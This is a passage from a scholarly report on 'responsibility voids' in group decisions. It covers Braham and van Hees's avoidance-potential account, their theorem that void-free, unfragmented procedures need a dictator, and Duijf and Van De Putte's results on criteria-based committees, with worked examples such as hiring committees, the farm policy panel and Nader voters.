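The draft doesn't offer a general answer either. Braham and van Hees would not demand an insincere vote from someone who regards it as immoral. They are reluctant to expect one when the question is about facts, especially if the members are on the committee for their expertise. They are more willing to expect one when members disagree about values or interests, as when a voter passes over her favourite candidate because that candidate can't win. Eligibility also depends on the situation, so a lie may become eligible if the others would otherwise do something seriously wrong.

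Their later work is firmer. In a passage from *Responsibility Voids* that Duijf and Van De Putte quote, they write that many votes take place in "what is essentially a strategic environment", where people may express opinions they don't hold. By 2018 they call insincere voting in the discursive dilemma a reasonable alternative and attribute Pettit's void to a moral rule against such voting.

The draft's more cautious position seems closer to the truth. Whether a candidate teaches well and whether a safety device works are largely questions of fact. Pettit's argument is even stronger for courts. A judge who finds that a contract existed, but reports that it didn't to get the verdict she favours, has abused her office. If she reports her finding honestly and the court then reaches a verdict she opposes, it is hard to see what else we could have expected of her as a judge.

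Insincere voting also has a drawback that the formula does not include. If every member who opposes the invitation votes no on everything, and every member who favours it votes yes on everything, the committee is in effect voting directly on the invitation. It then loses whatever it hoped to gain by voting on the criteria separately, such as being able to tell the candidate why it turned her down. Expecting every member to vote this way means expecting them to abandon the procedure they agreed to use. But if a member can see that the procedure is about to produce a serious harm, wanting to respect it is a poor excuse on its own.

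Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that Pettit's view neglects group members' ability to act strategically. Members can adjust their votes to get the result they want, so they control which attitudes the group forms and are responsible for its behaviour.

In earlier work, Moen used the same point against the claim that such groups are agents in their own right. List and Pettit's argument depends on members voting sincerely, but Moen thinks we should expect them to misreport their views on some questions so that the group reaches the conclusions they want on the questions they care about most. The group's attitudes would then follow from its members' preferences, and its procedure for keeping its judgements consistent would make no difference.

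If Moen is right about how people behave, the pattern in the hiring committee should be uncommon, since members who care about the invitation would have blocked it. This is a good reason to think that voids of Pettit's kind are rare, but a weaker reason to hold members responsible when they did vote honestly. A witness might truthfully report what she saw and so help to convict an innocent man. She had some control over the verdict, since she could have lied and perhaps saved him, but few people would hold her responsible for the mistake. Moen can fairly answer, for many committees, that members are there to decide, unlike witnesses. But that answer depends on what the role requires of a member, which her control over the result doesn't settle.

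The objection that members are responsible for their flawed judgements avoids the question of dishonesty. As Braham and van Hees read him, Hindriks assumes that expressing a true proposition is always eligible. If the candidate really was a poor researcher, B and C could have said so. They can't object that this would have been false, although they wouldn't have believed it.

### The voids that remain

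Braham and van Hees don't claim to have ruled out voids. Da Silva reports that *Responsibility Voids* distinguishes causal, epistemic and normative voids by which condition on responsibility fails.

In a causal void, no individual contributed to the outcome. This can't happen in a vote whose result was open. Everyone's votes together guarantee the result. If we remove them one at a time, at some point the remaining votes no longer guarantee it. The vote removed at that point was a necessary part of a set of votes sufficient for the result, so the person who cast it contributed.

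The argument breaks down if the outcome was inevitable from the start. Beckers gives a version of Harry Frankfurt's example. Jones wants a patient dead and injects him with a medicine that he knows will cause a fatal allergic reaction. Unknown to Jones, Smith is watching from behind a curtain and would have shot the patient if Jones had held back. Because the patient dies whatever Jones does, Beckers concludes that Jones could never be responsible on the game-theoretic version of the test, which is plainly the wrong result. Braham and van Hees maintain that their theory does allocate responsibility in Frankfurt's example, partly because nothing in the example rules out Jones knowing about Smith. Beckers answers that the whole literature treats Jones's ignorance as crucial. On his own method, Jones is responsible because the injection caused the reaction and the reaction caused the death.

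A normative void occurs when people had alternatives that would have lowered their chance of contributing, but none of these was eligible. Pettit's committee is an example if insincere voting is unacceptable. How rare normative voids are in committees therefore depends on whether members may vote insincerely. If experts and judges must always report what they believe, there will be normative voids in the bodies that most often vote on separate questions.

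An epistemic void comes from beliefs that were justified but false. Suppose three members each vote yes on a motion as a courtesy to its proposer, and each has excellent reasons to be certain that the other two will vote no. The motion passes by three votes to none. Each member had assigned a probability of 1 to her yes contributing nothing, so voting yes and voting no had the same avoidance potential. None of them had a better alternative, so none is responsible.

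Braham and van Hees are right to call the conditions for such a void peculiar. If a member had thought that each of the others had even a 1 per cent chance, independently, of voting yes, the avoidance potential of her own yes would have been 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The avoidance potential of a no would still have been 1, so she would be responsible. The void arises only if everyone who contributed was completely and justifiably certain of something that turned out to be false. Pettit's further excuse for his employees, that they may not have been able to foresee the likely effect of their procedure, does not meet this condition. An employee who understands the rule and allows some chance that her vote will help to bring about the pay cut already has a reason to vote differently.

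But the rule has a weakness, because it turns the slightest doubt into responsibility. A member who was 99 per cent sure of each colleague is responsible and one who was fully certain is not, although hardly anyone would treat them differently in practice. This is partly why epistemic voids come out so rare.

Braham and van Hees concluded in 2011 that the conditions for voids are "so restrictive as to reduce the philosophical or institutional significance" claimed for them. In 2018 they limited this conclusion to committees and admitted that their arguments were not very convincing elsewhere.

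### Two friends who fail to meet

Their example of a void outside committees is a missed appointment. Two friends, call them Ines and Tom, have agreed to meet but forgot to say whether at the station or at a café. Each must choose without knowing what the other will do. Ines goes to the station, Tom goes to the café, and they miss each other.

Ines and Tom both contributed to the failure, because their choices together guaranteed it and neither choice did so alone. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place. Whether Ines goes to the station or the café, she avoids contributing to a missed meeting only if Tom goes to the same place, which has a probability of 0.5. The same is true of Tom. Neither had an alternative with a higher avoidance potential, so neither is responsible, and the missed meeting is a responsibility void.

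The void can arise even when the beliefs aren't evenly balanced. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Tom will go to the station, perhaps because they met there last time, while Tom thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Ines will go to the café, because she likes it.

| | Avoidance potential of the station | Avoidance potential of the café | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.7 | 0.3 | Station |
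| Tom | 0.3 | 0.7 | Café |

Each chooses the place where the other seems more likely to be. Any other choice would have had a lower avoidance potential, so again neither is responsible. If Tom had expected Ines at the station with a probability of 0.7 and had gone to the café anyway, he would have been responsible.

Neither friend in this example was certain of anything false, since both allowed a 30 per cent chance of exactly what happened. In the three-person vote, a 1 per cent chance was enough to make a member responsible. The cases differ because a committee member who opposes a motion has a safe option, a no vote, which can't contribute to its passing whatever the others do. Ines and Tom have no safe option, because either place they choose could contribute to the failure, depending on where the other goes.

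Braham and van Hees deny that such failures are always trivial. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes a case of share-cropping in India as a real instance of the "stag hunt" and considers it one of the sources of poverty. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. If both settle for hares, they lose the larger catch. By Braham and van Hees's own rule, however, this differs from the missed appointment, where Ines and Tom had only reasonable options and neither could have chosen better. A hunter who goes after the stag can't contribute to the failure to catch it, so that choice has an avoidance potential of 1, while hunting a hare has an avoidance potential of 0. Both hare hunters are therefore responsible, unless it was unreasonable to expect them to risk going home with nothing. It may well be unreasonable to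 expect that of a poor farmer, in which case there is a normative void.

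## The theorem that shared decisions permit voids or divide responsibility

If some voids remain, one could try to remove them by changing the decision procedure. In a 2018 article in the *Economic Journal*, Braham and van Hees proved that when a decision has at least three possible outcomes, any procedure that never leaves a void and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator. People who share a decision without a dictator therefore have to accept that it may leave voids, or that those responsible for the outcome may be responsible for different parts of it.

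### Outcomes and their features

The parts of an outcome are its features. Let X be the set of all possible outcomes. A feature is any set of outcomes that is neither empty nor the whole of X, and an outcome has every feature that contains it. If the possible outcomes are x, y and z, then x has three features: {x}, {x, y} and {x, z}. The feature {x, y}, which x and y share, amounts to the fact that z did not happen. With m possible outcomes, each outcome has 2^(m−1) − 1 features, which is 3 when m is 3 and 511 when m is 10.

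A person is responsible for a feature if her choice contributed to it under the NESS test and some alternative had a higher avoidance potential than that choice. Braham and van Hees assume here that every alternative is reasonable, which sets aside the dispute about insincere votes.

The theorem concerns decision procedures, modeled as game forms in which each person has beliefs about what the others will do. A procedure is "complete" if, whatever people choose, each feature of the outcome has at least one person responsible for it. It is "uniform" if, whatever people choose, everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for exactly the same features. Braham and van Hees prove that every complete and uniform procedure has a dictator, a person who can force any of the possible outcomes.

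Completeness is hard to satisfy, because there is a void if no one is responsible for even a single feature. The two friends who missed each other are each responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

### Ben, Alice and Charlie

Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with a second hiring committee. An economics department is choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The candidate with the most votes wins, but the vote ends in a three-way tie. The chair's vote breaks the tie, and she voted for Ben, so he wins.

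In the smallest version of the case, the chair has two colleagues, one voting for Alice and the other for Charlie. Suppose each of the three thinks the others are equally likely to vote for any candidate.

| Feature of the outcome | Chair (voted for Ben) | Colleague who voted for Alice | Colleague who voted for Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Ben}: Ben gets the job | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
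| {Ben, Alice}: a social choice theorist gets the job | Responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| {Ben, Charlie}: a man gets the job | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |

Alice's supporter is responsible for the job going to a social choice theorist, because her vote and the chair's together ruled out Charlie, and she could have voted for him. She isn't responsible for the job going to a man, because voting for Alice was the best way to avoid that. She also isn't responsible for Ben himself getting the job. Her vote contributed to it, since she and Charlie's supporter could have outvoted the chair by agreeing on a candidate, but she had no better alternative. When she voted, backing Charlie seemed just as likely to split the opposition to Ben as backing Alice.

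The committee made one appointment, but only the chair is responsible for all of its features. This seems reasonable, since the three people did different things and the chair had more power.

### How the proof works

Suppose that a procedure is complete and uniform, and that someone is responsible for one feature of an outcome. Because there are no voids, each of the other features also has someone responsible for it. Because there is no fragmentation, everyone with any responsibility is responsible for the same features. So anyone who is responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them.

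A person can be said to aim at x if she chooses the option most likely to contribute to x. Braham and van Hees assume that this option is also her best way to avoid contributing to "not x", the feature shared by all the other outcomes. She is therefore never responsible for "not x", because she had no better alternative. If everyone aims at x and another outcome results, nobody is responsible for that outcome's feature "not x", which is a void. So if there are no voids, x must result whenever everyone aims at it.

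This means all the people together can force x. The rest of the proof shrinks this group to one person. Its longest step shows that if a group gets x by aiming at it while everyone else aims at something different, the group can get x whatever the others do.

Suppose the smallest group that can force x has at least two members, one of whom is Ann. Suppose also that Ann aims at y, the rest of her group at x, and everyone outside the group at z.

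- The result can't be a fourth outcome. Everyone would have aimed at something that didn't happen, so each would lack responsibility for one feature and therefore for all of them, which would leave a void.
- It can't be z, because then the people outside the group could force z while Ann's group could force x.
- It can't be x, because then the group could force x without Ann and would not be the smallest.

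The result must therefore be y, which means Ann can force y on her own. Now let Ann aim at x and everyone else at z. The result can't be z, because the others can't force z if Ann can force y. It can't be a third outcome either, because that would again leave a void. So Ann gets x against everyone else's opposition, which means she can force x alone, and the smallest group that could force x had only one member after all.

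The same argument shows that, for every outcome, one person can force it. It must be the same person each time, a dictator, because if one person could force x and another could force y, they could both try at once, but they couldn't both succeed.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

The argument needs three outcomes for people to aim at. With only two, such as "the motion passes" and "the motion fails", each outcome has a single feature, so responsibility cannot fragment. If three people decide between two outcomes by majority vote, and none is certain that both of the others will vote against her, everyone who voted for the result is responsible for it, so there are no voids either. This procedure is complete and uniform, and nobody is a dictator.

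The same decision can have two outcomes or more, depending on how one describes it, so a simple description may hide fragmented responsibility. In the report's first hiring committee, the candidate either gets an interview or doesn't, so responsibility cannot fragment. But if the outcome also includes the committee's official verdict on each of the three criteria, there are eight outcomes, and different people are responsible for each verdict: B and C for research, A and C for teaching, and A and B for administration.

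### Some combination of choices, not a likely one

Braham and van Hees's theorem applies to many kinds of procedure, including a single vote, a chain of decisions and a set of choices that people make independently. When Naumov and Tao compare it with their own later result about dictators and voids, they describe it as a theorem about committees that vote on separate criteria, though it isn't limited to them.

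The theorem's conclusion is quite weak, however. For any procedure without a dictator that meets the assumptions, some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, but that combination may be one that nobody expects.

Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a three-player game. If anyone chooses x, the outcome is x. If nobody chooses x but someone chooses y, the outcome is y. The outcome is z only if all three choose z. Suppose each player is certain the other two will choose z.

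| Choices of the three players | Outcome | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| z, z, z | z | All three players for every feature |
| x, z, z | x | The player who chose x for every feature, the others for none |
| y, z, z | y | The player who chose y for every feature, the others only for {y, z} |

If all three choose z, as everyone expects, there is neither a void nor fragmentation. Any player could have prevented z by choosing x or y, and each knew it.

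Braham and van Hees say that responsibility fragments if one player chooses x instead. They hold the two who chose z responsible for {x, z}, the fact that y did not happen. This seems to be a slip. The choice of x was enough to rule out y, so by their own definition of a cause the other two contributed nothing to that fact.

The point holds if the one player chooses y. Each of the others could then have chosen x, which would have overridden y, so they are responsible for x not happening. They aren't responsible for y itself, because they expected z and had no better way of avoiding y. Of the 27 possible combinations of choices, 18 are fragmented in this way or a similar one, and none contains a void. But all 18 include a choice that at least one player was certain nobody else would make.

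So the theorem doesn't show that shared decisions usually go wrong. How often they do depends on what people believe and how they actually choose.

### Do all the features matter?

Many features of an outcome don't matter morally. Braham and van Hees give the examples of a successful candidate being bald and the number of items in his tax return being prime. Voids and fragmentation would not be worrying if they affected only features like these.

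They reply that the proof doesn't use every feature. It uses only the fact that a particular outcome happened and the facts that each of the others did not. With ten possible outcomes, that is 10 of the 511 features. But with three, it is all of them, so the reply helps only when there are more than three possible outcomes.

A better reply is that people often care about these features. If Ben gets the job, Alice and Charlie can each ask who is responsible for the fact that they didn't get it. The objection is stronger when the outcomes differ only slightly. Suppose a factory could spill 10, 11 or 12 tonnes of oil, and it spills 12. Hardly anyone would mind if no one were responsible for the fact that it did not spill exactly 11.

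### The condition about aiming

The proof also assumes that the option most likely to contribute to an outcome is the best way to avoid contributing to its opposite. This is true of an ordinary vote, where voting for Alice can't help defeat her. Braham and van Hees admit that it may be difficult to establish exactly when the assumption holds, and they leave the question to future work.

It can fail when someone chooses how others will decide. Suppose the head of the department can let the chair alone choose between Ben, Alice and Charlie, or she can have the chair and two colleagues vote, with the chair breaking ties. She thinks the chair and both colleagues are each equally likely to favour any candidate.

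| Head's choice | Chance of contributing to Ben's appointment | Chance of contributing to his rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Let the chair choose | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Call a vote | 1/9 | 2/9 |

If she calls a vote, she contributes only when the two colleagues agree, because when they disagree the chair's preference wins under either method. Letting the chair choose is therefore the option most likely to contribute to Ben's appointment and also the one most likely to contribute to his rejection. The assumption fails, so the proof does not cover this procedure. The procedure may still allow voids or fragmentation, but showing this would require a separate argument. Since people often choose how others will decide, this is a real limit on the theorem.

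### Only individuals

Braham and van Hees consider only individual responsibility. They acknowledge that voids may disappear if groups can be responsible too, and that one could read the theorem as showing the limits of an individualistic approach.

*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020) replaces the ban on voids with a weaker requirement. If the harm was not inevitable, and chance and other uncertainties played no part, some group must be at least partly responsible for it. A group is any set of one or more people, even if they share no identity and cannot communicate. The two friends would count as a group, and together they could easily have met.

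This requirement is much easier to satisfy than Braham and van Hees's, but it also achieves less. Unlike Pettit's organised groups, a set of strangers can't answer for what it does or change how it acts. Collins likewise argues that we must ask which kinds of responsibility can apply to which kinds of collective. Calling a crowd responsible for a disaster may mean only that its members could have prevented it by coordinating, which leaves open what any of them should have done.

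Heitzig and Hiller also measure responsibility in degrees, as differences in the probability of harm between the available strategies. They do not let beliefs about what others will do reduce a person's responsibility, since they hold that people with free will could always act otherwise. Such a theory could be used to rate Alice's supporter as less responsible than the chair, whereas Braham and van Hees can only list the features for which each is responsible. But Heitzig and Hiller compared four ways of measuring responsibility and found none clearly best.

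### Why Braham and van Hees accept fragmentation

If the theorem's assumptions hold, designers of institutions must choose between a dictator, voids and fragmentation. Braham and van Hees quickly reject the dictator. Much of social life consists of decisions that people make separately, so no one could control them all. Where one person could decide for the group, the others would lose their influence and the group would lose the benefit of their knowledge.

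They also reject voids, because it is disturbing to permit institutions that can cause harm for which no one is responsible. They mention the gas leak at Bhopal, the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise and the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and warn that a void would let culpable managers off the hook. This wording is odd, since a manager who is culpable for the harm is responsible for it, so there is no void. They argue more convincingly that if someone is always responsible for a serious harm, decision-makers have a reason to prevent it from happening again.

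They add that most institutions already prevent voids. This claim may be too optimistic even for committees, because Duijf and Van De Putte later showed that some procedures allow voids even when insincere voting is acceptable.

That leaves fragmentation, which they think is often harmless or even desirable, because people who play different parts should be responsible for different things. But they also see three drawbacks, mainly in companies, schools and departments where people have the same role.

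One drawback is a lack of transparency. To compare Charlie's supporter with the chair, we have to decide how much it matters that the job went to a man and how much it matters that it went to Ben. Anyone who wants to escape blame can dispute the answer. Braham and van Hees think this dispute would not arise if everyone were responsible for the same features.

Uniformity would not end every argument about blame. Naumov and Tao are concerned about a "circle of blame" among people responsible for the same outcome. In one of their examples, Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Each can still blame the other, even though their responsibility isn't fragmented.

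One might also think that colleagues who had an equal opportunity to influence a decision should be equally responsible for the result. Braham and van Hees call this a radical ideal and concede that it may be too radical, since no procedure without a dictator can both guarantee it and exclude voids.

### The Nader voters

The remaining drawback is that people may be responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. Braham and van Hees take their example from the 2000 American presidential election, in which the Republican George W. Bush narrowly defeated the Democrat Al Gore. Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, had no realistic chance of winning. In Florida and New Hampshire, Bush won although Gore and Nader together received more than half the votes.

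Bush won the 2000 election by 271 electoral votes to 266, according to the electoral-vote table in the A-Mark Foundation's *What Was Ralph Nader's Potential Impact on the 2000 U.S. Presidential Election?* (2014). He needed both New Hampshire and Florida to win. If only New Hampshire had gone to Gore instead, Gore would have won by 270 to 267. If only Florida had, he would have won by 291 to 246.

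Braham and van Hees divide responsibility in the two states as follows.

| Voters | Bush won | Gore lost | Nader lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush voters | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Gore voters | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Nader voters | Responsible | | Not responsible |

They don't discuss whether Nader voters were responsible for Gore's defeat as such.

By the NESS test, even the Gore voters contributed to Bush's victory, since they could have joined the Nader voters and elected Nader. But they are not responsible for it, because voting for Gore was the best way to avoid contributing. Nader voters could have voted for Gore too and did not, so they are responsible for Bush's victory, even if they thought him the worst of the three. If one of them had voted for Gore instead, she would have been responsible for the defeat of the candidate she believed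 in. She could not express her values in her vote without being responsible for a result that went against them.

Braham and van Hees assume that most Nader voters were very far from Bush ideologically. Herron and Lewis (2007), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil Al Gore's Presidential Bid?*, studied individual ballots and found that Nader voters leaned only somewhat towards the Democrats. So fewer Nader voters probably faced a conflict with their values than the example suggests. But on this theory, a person's responsibility depends on the options she had, not on which she would have taken. A Nader voter who preferred Bush to Gore was as responsible for Bush's victory as one who preferred Gore, although she had little reason to mind it.

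Fragmentation is also unlikely to be the cause of the problem. The Nader voter's difficulty is that she has only one vote with which both to express her values and to keep out the worst candidate. She would face this difficulty even if every other voter were responsible for exactly the same features as she was.

### Can everyone disown the whole?

A more serious worry is that each person will accept responsibility for a small part of the outcome, but nobody will accept responsibility for all of it. Suppose only Alice's supporter and Charlie's supporter sit on the committee, and the rule gives the job to Ben unless they agree on someone else. Each thinks the other is equally likely to vote for Alice or Charlie. Each votes for their own favourite, so Ben gets the job although nobody voted for him.

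Alice's supporter is responsible for Charlie not getting the job, and Charlie's supporter is responsible for Alice not getting it. Together, these two facts mean that Ben got it. Yet neither supporter is responsible for Ben getting it, because switching to the other's favourite seemed just as likely to produce a disagreement. If Ben turns out to be a disastrous choice, each can say that they only rejected one of his rivals.

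By Braham and van Hees's definitions, this case has both fragmentation and a void, and the void is what lets the two disown the appointment. In a procedure without voids, someone must be responsible for {Ben} itself, as the chair was in the larger committee. Fragmentation alone is therefore the milder problem, because it can make the shares of blame hard to compare but still leaves someone responsible for the outcome as a whole.

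Even then, the shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm warrants. Philosophers cited by Da Silva have discussed this problem using the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash. A procedure can satisfy completeness and still leave such a shortfall, because completeness requires only that someone is responsible for each feature.

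## The view that it depends on the decision procedure

Braham and van Hees think voids in committees are rare as long as members may vote insincerely. Duijf and Van De Putte also allow insincere voting, and treat every possible ballot as acceptable. They prove that the hiring committee then can't produce a void, but that some other committees that vote on separate criteria can. Whether a void is possible depends on the rule that turns the committee's answers into a decision.

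### Criteria, thresholds and decisions

In a criteria-based decision procedure, each member answers yes or no on every criterion. The group's answer on a criterion is yes if the number of yes votes reaches that criterion's threshold. A fixed rule, the decision function, then determines the decision from the group's answers.

A procedure is ⟨N, C, D, T, f⟩, where N is the set of members, C the criteria, D the possible decisions, T the thresholds and f the decision function. An "opinion" is a set of answers, one for each criterion. Each ballot is an opinion, and so is the group's resulting set of answers. In the hiring committee, every threshold is 2, and f gives "invite" only for the opinion (yes, yes, yes).

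### Responsibility without probabilities

Avoidance potential, the measure that Braham and van Hees use, requires each member to have some idea of how likely the others are to vote each way. Duijf and Van De Putte instead assume full uncertainty, where members know the rules and regard every combination of the others' ballots as possible but assign no probabilities to these combinations.

One can still compare two ballots case by case without probabilities. A ballot weakly dominates another for avoiding a decision if it avoids that decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one case where the other would not. A member is responsible for a decision if the group makes it and some ballot weakly dominates the one she cast. If no ballot does, she has "maximally avoided" the decision and is not responsible for it. A void is a decision that the group makes even though every member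 maximally avoided it.

This makes it harder to hold someone responsible, because a ballot that would have been better in sixty cases and worse in one does not dominate hers. But the definition also drops a condition that protects people, namely that the member's vote must have contributed to the result. It requires only that she could have voted more safely. Suppose B and C say yes to everything about a job candidate, while A says yes only on administration. B and C's votes are enough for the invitation and no smaller set of votes needs A's, so under the NESS test A contributed nothing. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition still makes A responsible because three noes would have been a safer ballot, and that seems harsh.

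In the hiring committee, a no vote can never help the candidate, so a ballot of three noes weakly dominates every other ballot for avoiding an invitation. If the committee invites her, at least two members voted yes on research, and they are responsible. In the original pattern of votes, all three members are. Likewise, three yeses are the safest ballot for avoiding a rejection. If the committee rejects her, at least two members voted no on some criterion, and they are responsible. The committee therefore can't produce a responsibility void.

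### The farm policy committee

In Duijf and Van De Putte's example of a committee that does allow voids, three experts advise a government on a farm policy. They decide three questions by majority vote: whether the policy would create significant inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a surplus of food, and whether society needs such a surplus. The committee adopts the policy only if it would not create significant inequality and would produce a surplus if society needs one but not otherwise.

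| Inequality? | Surplus? | Need? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Adopt |
| No | No | No | Adopt |
| No | Yes | No | Reject |
| No | No | Yes | Reject |
| Yes | Either | Either | Reject |

Suppose all three experts judge that the policy would produce a surplus and create no inequality, but that the country doesn't need the extra food. The committee rejects the policy. If a food shortage then shows that the country did need the surplus, is any of the experts responsible for the rejection?

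An expert is responsible if one of the seven other ballots weakly dominates hers for avoiding rejection. A ballot does not dominate hers if there is a case in which hers leads to adoption and the other leads to rejection, and three such cases are enough to rule out all seven.

| Her two colleagues' ballots (inequality, surplus, need) | Result of her ballot (no, yes, no) | Ballots that would lead to rejection |
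|---|---|---|
| No, yes, yes and no, no, yes | Adopt | Any with "no" on surplus |
| No, no, no and no, no, yes | Adopt | Any with "yes" on need |
| No, no, no and yes, no, no | Adopt | Any with "yes" on inequality |

In the case in the top row, her colleagues disagree about the surplus and agree that there is a need. Her yes on surplus makes the group's answers no, yes, yes, and the committee adopts the policy. Had she answered no on surplus, the group would have found a need and no surplus, and rejected it. The other rows work in the same way. Every other ballot differs from hers on at least one question, so the table covers them all. (The top two cases come from Duijf and Van De Putte, who deal with the inequality question through a general theorem.)

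None of the three experts could have done more to avoid rejection, so none is responsible, and the rejection is a responsibility void. The same is true whenever all three say there would be no inequality and the committee still rejects the policy. Of the 512 possible combinations of ballots, 384 lead to rejection, and 32 of those are voids of this kind.

In Pettit's case, the employees all opposed the pay cut, whereas each of these experts gave answers that call for rejection, which was the outcome. It is strange to say that three people bear no responsibility for a decision that each would have made alone. Hindriks would hold them responsible for any carelessness in judging the need for food, but what a member believed and how well she judged the question make no difference under the definition.

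The assumption of full uncertainty also matters a great deal. Suppose an expert thinks all 64 combinations of her colleagues' ballots are equally likely. Her ballot leads to adoption in 18 of them, while three noes would lead to adoption in 30. If passing up the ballot most likely to avoid the harm makes a person responsible, all three experts are responsible. The committee has no voids on this test, because the best ballots for avoiding rejection are no-no-no and no-yes-yes. If all three experts choose between these two, at least two cast the same ballot, and the committee adopts the policy.

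The void can still arise under other expectations, for example if each expert has excellent reasons to expect the colleagues described in the top row of the table and turns out to be wrong. But someone who thinks we should treat complete ignorance as equal odds has no reason to accept the void in its original form.

### Which procedures allow voids

Duijf and Van De Putte prove a shortcut that avoids checking every ballot against every combination of the others' ballots. It depends on how each criterion affects a given decision, d. Changing the group's answer on a criterion from no to yes, with its other answers fixed, may move the decision to d or away from it. A criterion counts in one direction if the change can have only one of these effects, and is mixed if it can have both. In the farm committee, inequality counts only towards rejection. Surplus is mixed because it favours adoption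 if there is a need and rejection if there isn't. Need is also mixed.

For a criterion that counts in one direction, there is a right answer for avoiding d: no if it counts towards d, and yes if it counts against. Let R(d) be the set of opinions that give the right answer on all such criteria, whatever they answer on the others. The theorems state that:

- a ballot O maximally avoids d if and only if O ∈ R(d);
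- a procedure can't produce a void for d if and only if f(O) ≠ d for every O ∈ R(d).

The second theorem follows from the first. If some opinion in R(d) leads to d, all the members could cast it as their ballot, and the result would be a void. Conversely, if every member casts a ballot from R(d), they all agree on the criteria that count in one direction, so the group gives the right answers on them too, and its opinion is in R(d). So if no opinion in R(d) leads to d, the group can't decide on d.

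For rejection in the farm committee, R(d) contains the four opinions with a "no" on inequality. Two of them lead to rejection, so voids are possible. The proof also shows that any criteria-based procedure that allows a void for some decision allows one in which every member's own ballot supports that decision, as with the unanimous experts.

The result also has a geometrical version. With three criteria, the eight opinions are the corners of a cube, and neighbouring corners differ in one answer. The procedure is free of voids for d if and only if the set of corners that do not lead to d has what Duijf and Van De Putte call an "affine core". This is a single corner, an edge, a face or the whole cube, lying entirely within the set. From any corner in the set, it must also be possible to reach some corner of the core by changing the answers on which the two corners differ, in any order, without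 leaving the set.

In the hiring committee, the corner (no, no, no) is such a core for the decision to invite, because changing yeses to noes never produces an invitation. In the farm committee, only two corners avoid rejection, and they are diagonally opposite on a face. Every path between them passes through a rejection, so there is no core.

### When every criterion counts in one direction

A decision function is monotonic for a decision d if no criterion is mixed. Voids for d are then impossible, because R(d) contains the opinions least favourable to d. If even these led to d, all other opinions would too, and the group would have had nothing to decide. So if the group decides on d, at least one member must have given an answer other than the one least favourable to d, and that member is responsible.

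One criterion may still count for adopting a policy while another counts against it. If the farm committee adopted any policy that produced a surplus without creating inequality, surplus would count only for adoption and inequality only against it, and there would be no voids.

This protection is easily lost. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a hiring committee that invites a candidate who meets all three criteria, rejects one who meets none, and discusses any other candidate at a meeting. They note that chairs of scientific conferences often sort papers in a similar way. Every criterion is mixed for the decision to discuss, because one more yes can move a candidate into the middle category or out of it. Every ballot therefore maximally avoids that decision, and no one is responsible for it. If an excellent candidate takes another job while waiting for the meeting, the delay is a responsibility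 void.

That void, too, disappears if each member thinks the others' ballots are all equally likely. The best way to avoid a discussion is then to answer yes to everything or no to everything, and a member who does neither is responsible. But to vote this way, she would have to ignore what she thinks of the candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Expecting that of her is much less reasonable than expecting a member who opposes an invitation to vote against it.

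Monotonicity is sufficient to rule out voids, but not necessary. Duijf and Van De Putte give an abstract counterexample, and a panel that funds research could have the same structure. Suppose the panel votes on whether a project is original, whether it is rigorous and whether its field is new. It funds a project in a new field if it judges the project original, and a project in an established field if it judges the project rigorous. The newness of the field is a mixed criterion, since it helps an original but careless project and hurts a rigorous but unoriginal one. Yet any member who wants to avoid funding a project can vote that it is neither original nor rigorous. If every member does so, the panel rejects the project whether or not it considers the field new. Similarly, members who want to avoid a rejection can vote yes on both, and if they all do, the panel funds the project. The panel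 therefore allows no voids.

A procedure may also allow voids for one decision and rule them out for another. If the farm committee adopts a policy, a majority must have voted that it creates no inequality. Those members are responsible because they could have voted that it does, which would have been the safest way to avoid adoption. Someone is therefore always responsible for adopting a policy, but not always for rejecting one. Experts who fear blame might then be too ready to reject good policies. Duijf and Van De Putte suggest that an institution may care more about one kind of void. A department that minds turning away good candidates more than interviewing weak ones should first make sure that someone is responsible for each rejection.

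### Too few responsible members

Even if someone is responsible for a decision, that person may be only one member of a large committee. Duijf and Van De Putte therefore define a "majoritarian responsibility void", in which the members responsible for a decision do not form a majority of the group. They prove that if an odd number of members settle every criterion by simple majority, a procedure that rules out ordinary voids for a decision also rules out majoritarian ones.

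To see why, suppose only a minority is responsible for d. Then a majority gave the answer that counts against d on every criterion that counts in one direction. Since each criterion is settled by majority vote, the group gave those answers too. In a procedure without voids, such answers can't lead to d. So in these committees, either the procedure sometimes leaves no one responsible for a decision, or more than half the members are responsible every time the committee makes it.

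The result doesn't hold for every threshold. Suppose a hiring committee has seven members and each criterion needs five yes votes. Four members vote yes on everything, the other three vote no on research, and the committee rejects the candidate. Only those three are responsible, although the procedure allows no ordinary void.

### Vetoes and other restrictions

The theorems apply only when each threshold is at least 2 and lower than the number of members, so that no member can settle a criterion alone. This excludes committees of two and any procedure that gives each member a veto on some criterion. The proofs need this restriction because they rely on cases in which a member's answer is decisive on one criterion and makes no difference on the others.

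Without it, the theorems can fail. Suppose the farm committee drops the question of inequality, and a single yes vote is enough to decide each of the two remaining questions in favor of yes. The committee still adopts the policy if surplus and need are both present or both absent. Both criteria are mixed, so the theorems would imply a void for rejection. But an expert who votes yes on both questions guarantees adoption, whatever the others do. If the committee rejects the policy, no one voted yes on both, and all of them are responsible. The rule removes the void by giving each member more power. Duijf and Van De Putte leave open which conditions would replace theirs when such rules are allowed.

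They also leave open what happens if some ballots, such as insincere ones, aren't acceptable. Other possible extensions include criteria with more than two answers, such as a five-point scale, and estimates of how often voids would occur.

### Cooperation and competition

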